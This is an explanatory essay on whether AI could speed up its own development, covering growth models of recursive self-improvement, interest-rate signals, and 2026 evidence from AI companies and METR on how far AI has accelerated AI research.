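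If a new drug needs two years of laboratory design and eight years of clinical trials, AI that reduces the design time to zero shortens development from ten years to eight. A team that works on one drug after another becomes 25% more productive, and further improvements in design add nothing to that gain.

If AI does a given share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, output can rise to at most its old level divided by the share people still do. Automating half the work doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. Each is a one-time rise, not a lasting growth rate. For output to keep growing by 20% a year, the share people still do would have to shrink by a sixth every year.

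The last few tasks to be automated therefore matter most. In Nordhaus's example, an airline that goes from two pilots per plane to one doubles its output per pilot, but switching to drones that need no pilot makes output per pilot infinite. He also notes that the list of tasks keeps changing, because innovation creates new work while machines take over the old. Unless machines take over new tasks as fast as they appear, there will always be some tasks that need people and limit growth.

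*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, fits a model with weak links to the history of American automation and lets machines take over both production and research. In the model, growth accelerates so slowly that output is only about 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19% higher in 2060. This result assumes that the past pace of automation is a guide to the future, which someone who expects AI to automate work much faster will not accept. But it shows that growth could stay ordinary for decades even if the long-run path leads to something like a singularity.

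Output statistics can also lag because they are slow to include new goods and leave out most of the value of free goods.

If "singularity" means an economic transformation, slow output growth in 2026 is good evidence that none had occurred by then, but poor evidence that none was underway, because weak links would keep growth slow in the early years of a transformation.

### Interest rates as a forward-looking sign

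Financial markets might give an earlier signal, because investors act on what they expect. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in January 2023 using real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation.

Someone who learns that she will inherit a fortune in ten years has little reason to save now, and may want to borrow. If everybody expects to be much richer, everybody wants to borrow and hardly anyone wants to lend, so real interest rates rise until enough people are willing to postpone spending. Expecting a catastrophe has the same effect, because people see no point in saving for a future they don't expect to live to see. High real rates therefore don't show whether investors expect a boom or a disaster, but low ones suggest that they expect neither.

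In its simplest form, the relationship is:

real interest rate = impatience + expected growth of consumption + yearly risk of extinction

With impatience at 1% a year, expected growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 20%, the interest rate would be 21%. These figures assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If its value falls faster than that, interest rates rise more with expected growth.

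Nordhaus reached the opposite conclusion, that the return on capital and real interest rates would fall to zero as growth accelerates. This is hard to reconcile with his own equation, in which each unit of capital produces more every year and should therefore earn more. His model also fixes the fraction of income that people save, so it leaves out the change in saving that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish rely on.

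They supported their argument with data on inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with prices. Across countries, higher expected growth went with higher real rates. They concluded from the low long-term rates at the time that markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years.

A low interest rate is good evidence that investors do not consider explosive growth nearly certain, but they may still give it a substantial chance of less than 50%. Suppose a thirty-year bond would pay 3% a year in normal times, and investors think the economy might grow 20% a year in the last ten of those years. If they were certain of this boom, the bond would have to pay about 9%. If they gave it a 50% chance, the formula implies about 4.8%, and a 10% chance implies only about 3.3%. Extra money would matter much less to people during the boom, so when investors are unsure, the bond's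 price depends mostly on what its payout would be worth to them without one.

In a later test, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model, this means investors lowered their expectations of growth, or thought an extreme outcome of either kind less likely. Perhaps the releases disappointed people who had expected more. Because there were few releases, other news from the same weeks could also have affected the result.

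Thirty-year inflation-linked American bonds yielded about 1.5% when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their argument, and roughly 2.5% in late 2025. That rise of one percentage point is larger than the rise that a 10% chance of the boom in the example would produce. But heavy government borrowing also raises rates, and so does a rush to build data centres, whether or not the investment pays off. Researchers could separate these causes by checking whether rates rise most for the distant years in which investors expect AI to transform the economy, and whether they rise in countries that are neither borrowing heavily nor building data centres.

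## The condition for self-sustaining improvement

Nordhaus's model leaves out the feedback loop in Good's intelligence explosion, in which better machines speed up their own improvement. AI researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, a term that covers any use of AI systems to build better AI systems, whether people do most of the work or none of it. A weak loop adds a little to the progress people would have made anyway, while a strong enough one would keep speeding up progress with no extra people or computers.

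### The growth equation

Most models of the loop start from one equation:

dA/dt = k·A^r

A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much a more capable AI speeds up progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so A grows exponentially. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so A keeps growing but by a smaller percentage each year. If r is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the speed, so each doubling takes less time than the last and A goes to infinity at a definite date.

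Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year. The equation gives these values of A:

| Years from the start | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | Infinite |

When r is above 1 and A starts at 1, the singularity occurs after 1/(k × (r − 1)) years, which here is 1/(0.5 × 0.2), or ten years. When r = 1, there is no date at which it occurs.

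Yet the curves are hard to tell apart at first. When A has doubled, its growth rate is 0.57 a year if r is 1.2 and 0.50 a year if r is 1, a difference of about 15%. A doubles only a month sooner if r is 1.2. Researchers who could measure growth rates only to within 20% could not tell which curve A was following.

### Where the exponent comes from

Many recent models derive r from a theory of research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

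dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures the gain from more labour, and is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

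With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, growth slows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that this has been normal. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research.

AI could change this by doing the research itself. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, C. The amount of AI labour is then C × A. Putting this in place of L gives:

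dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays constant, this equation has the same form as the growth equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore explodes when λ is larger than β, which means the gain from extra AI labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2, as in the last column of the table. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8 and growth slows.

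Some authors instead use r for the ratio λ/β. This ratio also equals 1 when λ equals β, so the threshold is the same, but the values differ. In the explosive example, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5.

This model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) write that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably change little. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems that can do research could also work on making their successors smarter.

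### Explosive growth without a singularity

A technological singularity need not be a mathematical one. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) notes that many people who expect a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth. He takes the term to mean that a machine able to redesign itself improves exponentially and soon exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. An r of exactly 1 would be enough for this kind of singularity if k were large.

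Walsh doubted that even this would happen. Suppose a machine's first redesign makes it 50% more intelligent and every later one adds half as much as the one before. It could redesign itself forever and never reach twice its original intelligence. The example shows that endless self-improvement can produce limited gains, but it doesn't show that real gains would halve each time.

He also argued that being good at a task is different from being good at improving the method behind it. In 2016 he pointed out that better speech recognition had not improved the learning algorithms that produced it. That example is dated now that language models write code for their successors.

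Ord works out when growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity and when it does not. He replaces A^r with any function f(A) that gives the speed of progress at each level of capability. The time A takes to cross a short stretch of capability is the length of the stretch divided by the speed. Adding up all the stretches gives the time to infinity:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

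If the total is finite, there is a singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition and adds that progress must not stop along the way.

If f(A) is A·log A, growth is still super-exponential, because the percentage growth rate equals log A, so it rises as A does. But the doubling times shrink too slowly for their total to be finite, so A remains finite at every date. If A starts at 10 and time is in years, A passes 500 after one year and 24 million after two.

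Research might follow this pattern if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the research community's size. Ord found that Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the singularity, had preferred the same formula in 2003. Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity was unlikely because he did not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

In the growth equation, A·log A gives super-exponential growth without a singularity, but it is a narrow borderline case between r = 1 and any higher value of r. Such growth becomes much less unusual once a model includes the time it takes to build each new system.

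### Generation time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a successor before it can contribute to research. Ord calls the length of one round of this loop the generation time.

A singularity is impossible if every generation takes at least some fixed minimum time. If the minimum is one month, for example, there can be at most twelve generations in a year. Each adds a finite amount of capability, so the total gain is finite however large the individual gains are. A singularity requires generation times to shrink so fast that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period, and capability must also grow without limit.

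In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case of self-sustaining improvement in which AI researchers run on computers and their work doubles the speed of those computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, so the singularity would come then.

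Whether a singularity occurs depends surprisingly little on how much A grows in each round. Ord compares two extreme cases, illustrated here with numbers. In the first, A starts at 1, the rounds last one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. After little more than two years A has 620 digits, but there is never a singularity. In the second, A also starts at 1, but the rounds shrink very slightly faster, with round n taking 1/n^1.01 years, and each adds only 1/n to A. After fifty years A has only reached about 70, but it goes to infinity shortly after year 100. To people living through these histories, the one without a singularity would seem far more dramatic.

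Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, observe that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, and suggest that both could become progressively faster, which would shorten generation times. Ord expects generation times to reach a floor rather than shrink towards zero. It can take decades to develop a successor to the machines that print computer chips, and months to design a better training process. An AI system can redesign the software around a fixed model in seconds, but he thinks the gains from that alone would soon run out.

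He finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Growth would speed up as AI took over research from people, settle at a fast exponential rate once generation times could not get any shorter, and then flatten as capability approached some limit.

The process could be dangerous even without accelerating. If AI capability doubled every month, it would increase about 4,000-fold in a year. Ord warns that even a simple tenfold speed-up of today's research would bring a decade of progress every year.

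### What measurements can establish

Ord shows that a rising growth rate does not always lead to a singularity, although it does in the growth equation, where it means that r is above 1. If a measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, the measure follows roughly e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, which is finite at every date. Shrinking doubling times do not prove that a singularity is coming either, because a doubling can take less time when each round achieves more, even if the rounds are no shorter. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

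The blow-up condition depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has reached. Progress could speed up across the measured range and then slow down, or slow down and later recover. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, "local measurements" can neither confirm nor rule out that an explosion is underway.

He counts a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against it. Knowing whether r is rising or falling, and how far generation times could still shrink, would also help. But small differences near the threshold lead to completely different futures, and measures of AI ability are too rough to detect them, as the 15% difference in the example with r = 1.2 shows.

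Whether growth is exponential or super-exponential can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A singularity depends less on the scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

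The exceptions are measures that can become infinite when nothing else does. One is the time horizon, published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A system that stopped making mistakes on tasks of this kind would have an infinite time horizon, but its reliability would only have reached 100%, and it might still be bad at things the tasks do not test, such as learning from few examples. A time horizon growing towards infinity would therefore not be enough to show that intelligence was too.

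### A reproduction number for AI research

An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a similar test for AI:

R = χ·a/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could raise research productivity by 10%, but only 60% of that benefit survives, and the gain makes further progress 5% harder. R is then 0.6 × 10/5, or 1.2, and small gains amplify each other from one generation to the next. If slow human review cuts the surviving fraction to 40%, R falls to 0.8 and the effects of small gains fade.

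Burtsev's test is closely related to the ratio λ/β. He measures capability on a logarithmic scale, so a in the research model is the same as λ, and σ is the same as β. If no benefit is lost, R equals λ/β.

In Burtsev's account, self-amplification begins when R rises above 1, which is not tied to a particular level of intelligence. I. J. Good thought it would begin with a machine far more intelligent than any person. Burtsev's condition could be met earlier, while people are still involved, or it could fail for a very capable system whose discoveries rarely reach its successor.

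The speed of progress alone does not prove whether improvement is self-amplifying. In the basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing R, and amplification is very weak when R is only just above 1. Laboratories can also exceed the threshold of 1 together when neither would alone. If two equal laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each adds 0.5 to the other's through shared ideas, the pair has an R of 1.2.

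In Burtsev's simulations, a world without feedback reaches human-level AI after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. Weak feedback brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years, even though R never reaches 1. With the strongest feedback, the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence shrinks from 72 years to less than six months. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured a, χ or σ. Where R does exceed 1, it falls below 1 again as the simulation approaches the limit Burtsev built into it, although a scientific breakthrough could raise that limit.

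Neither Burtsev nor Ord puts the threshold at a level of intelligence, and both reject a steep benchmark curve as proof. Both also say that the length of a round limits how fast an explosion can go. In Burtsev's model, with R at 1.5 and half a year per round, the effect of a small gain takes at least ten months to double, however much the laboratory spends.

Burtsev asks whether gains are amplifying now, while Ord asks whether the process will continue to a singularity. This difference explains most of their apparent disagreement over what a measurement can prove. Burtsev's R is a local quantity, so a good enough estimate would confirm that self-amplification had started. Ord denies that local measurements can confirm an explosion. AI research could have an R above 1 for three years and then stall, in which case it would have met Burtsev's condition even though no singularity had been underway.

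Burtsev hopes that changes in R may become detectable before the most visible acceleration. Ord, however, expects measurement to be least reliable when R is close to 1. Unless R jumps, it has to pass through those values, so early warning would be hardest to get when it was most useful.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill have tried to estimate the ratio λ/β from past research. They first used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty was large and the range of estimates extended below 1.

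They also used figures for OpenAI since late 2022. If software improves at a steady rate, λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Each year, efficiency roughly tripled, while OpenAI's spending on computing rose about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing makes up two-thirds of the weight in research effort, the ratio is about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1.

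Both methods leave out relevant research. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as a technique from computer vision that most language models now use. Counting OpenAI's staff misses academics whose work the company builds on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the laboratories, so including it could raise the ratio.

### The dispute over computing power

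These estimates assume that more AI labour can replace everything else research needs. But research also needs computing power to run experiments, and in an explosion driven by software alone, the number of AI researchers would grow rapidly while the number of chips stayed the same. In Ho and Whitfill's baseline model, labour provides only a third of the effect, which cuts the ratio to about 0.3 for OpenAI and puts all their estimates below 1. If labour and computing power are harder to substitute for each other than the baseline assumes, extra labour eventually adds nothing, and there is no explosion regardless of the value of λ/β.

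In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson examines a standard formula for this case. With equal weights for labour, L, and computing power, K, it is:

pace of research = (½·L^ρ + ½·K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ (rho) is negative, the term for labour shrinks towards zero as labour increases, so computing power limits how fast software can progress. With ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. With ρ at −0.5, the factor would be only 4, though that would still fit four years of progress into one. These values of ρ correspond to 0.83 and 0.67 in the elasticity of substitution that Nordhaus used, so a modest disagreement about the elasticity leads to a large disagreement about how much software progress could speed up.

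One reader objected that the ratio of labour to computing in AI research has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming the hard bottleneck that the formula predicts. Davidson found this fairly convincing and moved towards a ρ above −0.2. He thought the objection weaker if the scarce input is experiments almost as large as the biggest training runs, because a laboratory can run few of those even when it has plenty of chips.

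Josephson's team gives a reason to take that version seriously in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?*, which found that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to discover and test. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour and computing can replace each other from changes in their relative prices. Cunningham's team, which includes Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill would rather randomly assign computing budgets to groups of researchers and compare how much each group discovers.

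Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking how much a better model must help research for the loop to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Raising the score by one point takes about 15% more software efficiency. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more effort. The loop sustains itself if a one-point gain alone adds about 15% to research effort.

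They roughly estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by 9%. They get this figure by spreading the fourfold rise in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey over the 16 points gained since early 2025. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. By one of the listed estimates, software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. If productivity only doubled, each point supplied about 4%, which is too little to reach either threshold.

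A self-sustaining loop could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress may accelerate first on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making algorithms more efficient, while staying slow on most other work. If AI speeds up only part of the software, the rest limits the overall gain, just as slow tasks hold back economic growth.

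## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all described how much of their own research AI now does. Some of their measures count inputs, such as the share of code that AI writes, while others track outcomes, such as how fast new models improve. Inputs are easier to count, but only outcomes can show that progress has sped up. AI could write all of a company's code without speeding up its research if another part of the work was already the slowest.

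### Code written by AI

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its main programs. Before February 2025 the share had been in the low single digits. The Decoder adds from the same publication that Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Google has described AI as part of almost all its work on code and technical design, to varying degrees, in a statement quoted by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

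If AI writes 90% of the code and people write as much as before, there is ten times as much code, but the engineers aren't ten times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing that share, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code that has very little value.

The eightfold rise in output is harder to dismiss. A reader of a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered engineers who had spent half their time coding. If each piece of code still needed as much other work, such as planning and review, even instant coding could only double their output. Since output rose eightfold, engineers must now spend much less time on that other work for each piece of code. Either AI is speeding up planning and review too, or much of the new code gets little of either because it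 matters less.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found something like the second pattern in software development generally. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary of their work, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

### Research that AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads". The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company released the index alongside measurements meant to convey the pace of AI development.

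The index uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI does nothing at level 0, while at level 5 it finds a problem, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use with no human involved. At level 4, called "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

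Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its AI R&D work Claude led, based on Slack messages and other internal documents. It acknowledged the risk of having AI assess AI-made work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the models overstated Claude's share, they probably did so in both February and August, so the rise between those months is more trustworthy than the share reported for either one.

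But a real rise in the share doesn't necessarily mean that AI has taken over work from people. Suppose a laboratory does 100 tasks, of which AI leads one. AI then makes it easy to do 34 more tasks that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, and leads all of them. It now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, while people still lead 99. The share can also jump when a small improvement moves many tasks from level 3 to level 4 at once.

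Even if AI did 26% of the old work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the work they still lead.

A test of research judgement gives one reason to think that AI could take over more of that work. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Anthropic's June publication, report that the company compared Claude's decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, did better than the researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Wang's argument from the Riemann proof to AI research depends on AI having this kind of judgement. However, Anthropic was testing its own model, and choosing well at a given point in a project is easier than choosing the project.

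### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

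That could still save a lot of time. If half the tasks need an hour of help each and the rest need none, one person can support sixteen tasks in an eight-hour day. But the company can't finish a seventeenth that day by running more copies of the system. It needs another person or a system that needs less help.

The few outside tests of whole research projects have gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, and companies have released stronger models since.

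For comparison, Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. They note that workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam examined the companies' own charts and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues also observed that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, which fits Naam's reading. Even if scores stay flat on tasks that AI cannot finish, it could still save researchers a lot of time on other tasks.

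In November, Epoch AI tried six newer models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. Epoch's *Our latest work* reports that none met the organization's standard for an employee. The tasks came from a research group rather than an AI laboratory, but Epoch had no product to sell and could judge the results as an employer would.

### How much faster researchers think they work

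Companies have also asked their staff how much AI helps. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview. By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated their average gain at about twelvefold, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

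People are not good at judging this. METR (2026) found that a staff survey Anthropic had used in its February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The twelvefold figure came from informal Slack polls, which METR also considered very weak evidence.

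Even an accurate survey of staff productivity would not show how fast Anthropic's research is progressing, which has to be measured directly, because people who work faster may still have to wait for experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of people's work would be enough. If staff were twelve times as productive, progress would be much faster than double the old pace under Redwood Research's estimate, but less than double under Anthropic's.

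### Progress with and without AI

Anthropic's test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September, did not find a doubling either.

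Determining how much of an acceleration is due to AI requires comparing a company's actual progress with the progress it would have made in the same months, with the same people and chips, but without AI's help. Nobody can observe the progress it would have made without AI, so the usual substitute is the company's past pace. This can mislead, because other things have changed besides AI.

New techniques can speed up AI progress even when people do almost all the research, so faster progress alone doesn't show that AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than before. Claude still wrote almost none of Anthropic's code then. Epoch AI connects the timing of this speedup with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning.

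The result also depends on when the faster period is assumed to have begun. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes two estimates from Anthropic's own data for Mythos Preview. If the trend changed with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, or 1.86 times the old rate. If it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, more than four times the old rate. The second estimate depends heavily on a single jump over two months.

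### METR's assessment

The best evidence so far comes from METR, an organization outside the AI companies, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October 2026. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

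METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of this number (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). Staff said that research advanced mainly with AI's assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions. This fits the index, since the 26% of work that Claude led would not be enough to explain a doubling.

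If 80% of the acceleration came from AI, AI less than doubled the pace of progress. At 1.9 times the old pace, the extra speed is 0.9, and AI's share is 0.72. Without that share, Anthropic would have been working at 1.18 times the old pace, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. But AI was already helping a little during the earlier period. If it made research 10% faster then, its total effect now would be a speedup of about 1.8 times. METR's range is wide enough that the true figure could be above or below two.

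Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He also points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. The estimate was 1.7 times in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and it reached 1.9 only when METR added models that Anthropic had not released.

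The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved in general. Infobae also reports that METR warned the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make the current pace look faster than it is.

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR also does not seem to have been looking for the result it found. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

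The main weakness is that outsiders can't check the work. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that the company removed most of the evidence that had the greatest influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and rapid progress may appeal to investors. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He promised a separate analysis by Anthropic within weeks.

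| Measure | Figure | Who produced it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Over 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic | None reported |
| Share of research that AI leads | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic, with its own models as raters | None reported |
| "Automated research intern" | Reached, September 2026 | OpenAI | None reported |
| Productivity gain from AI | About 12 times, October 2026 | Anthropic's staff, in informal polls | METR considered it very weak evidence |
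| Pace of improvement in models | 1.9 times the earlier pace, October 2026 | METR, from Anthropic's data | METR is itself an outsider, but the public can't see most of its key evidence |

### Is the loop self-sustaining?

A doubled pace would not show that AI progress can keep accelerating by itself, because Anthropic has also been adding researchers and computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate of the loop's strength in September 2026, before METR's assessment came out. Cunningham and one of his co-authors, Parker Whitfill, work at METR, so the estimate and the assessment are not entirely separate sources. The condition for a self-sustaining loop multiplies three numbers:

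return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of software efficiency > 1

The first number is 1, because software efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate. The third is about 6.5, because the Epoch index rises by 6.5 points when efficiency grows 2.7-fold, or one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. To meet the condition, the second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, hence the threshold of 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

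They estimated the actual gain at 9% per point from the engineers' fourfold figure. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing it by the 16 points gained gives about 0.09. The product is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, so they judged that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

The true product could be lower, because engineers probably overestimate their gains and their labour is only one input to research. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If it grew fivefold while efficiency still tripled, each point would have to add about 23% instead of 15%.

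But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point. Anthropic's staff reported twice as large a gain from their newest internal model as from Mythos 5. Five successive gains of 15% equal a doubling, so if the staff are right and the newer model scores less than five points above Mythos 5, the latest gains would exceed the 15% threshold. METR's doubts about the polls apply to this calculation too.

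Chan, Winter and 20 co-authors similarly think that productivity gains from AI have not reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues' calculation for this, so it is not a second estimate. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic speed-up that compresses years of advances into months or less, and treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for one.

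Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, are among the authors, as are OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, so people inside and outside the companies take the possibility seriously. The insiders know more about the latest systems than most academics, but their employers benefit if people believe that AI is about to transform research.

They also calculate what would happen if AI did all AI research and nothing else held it back. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gives 1.40 for λ (the gain from more research labour) and 1.01 for β (the growing difficulty of finding ideas). With these values, the first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months, and each later one 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

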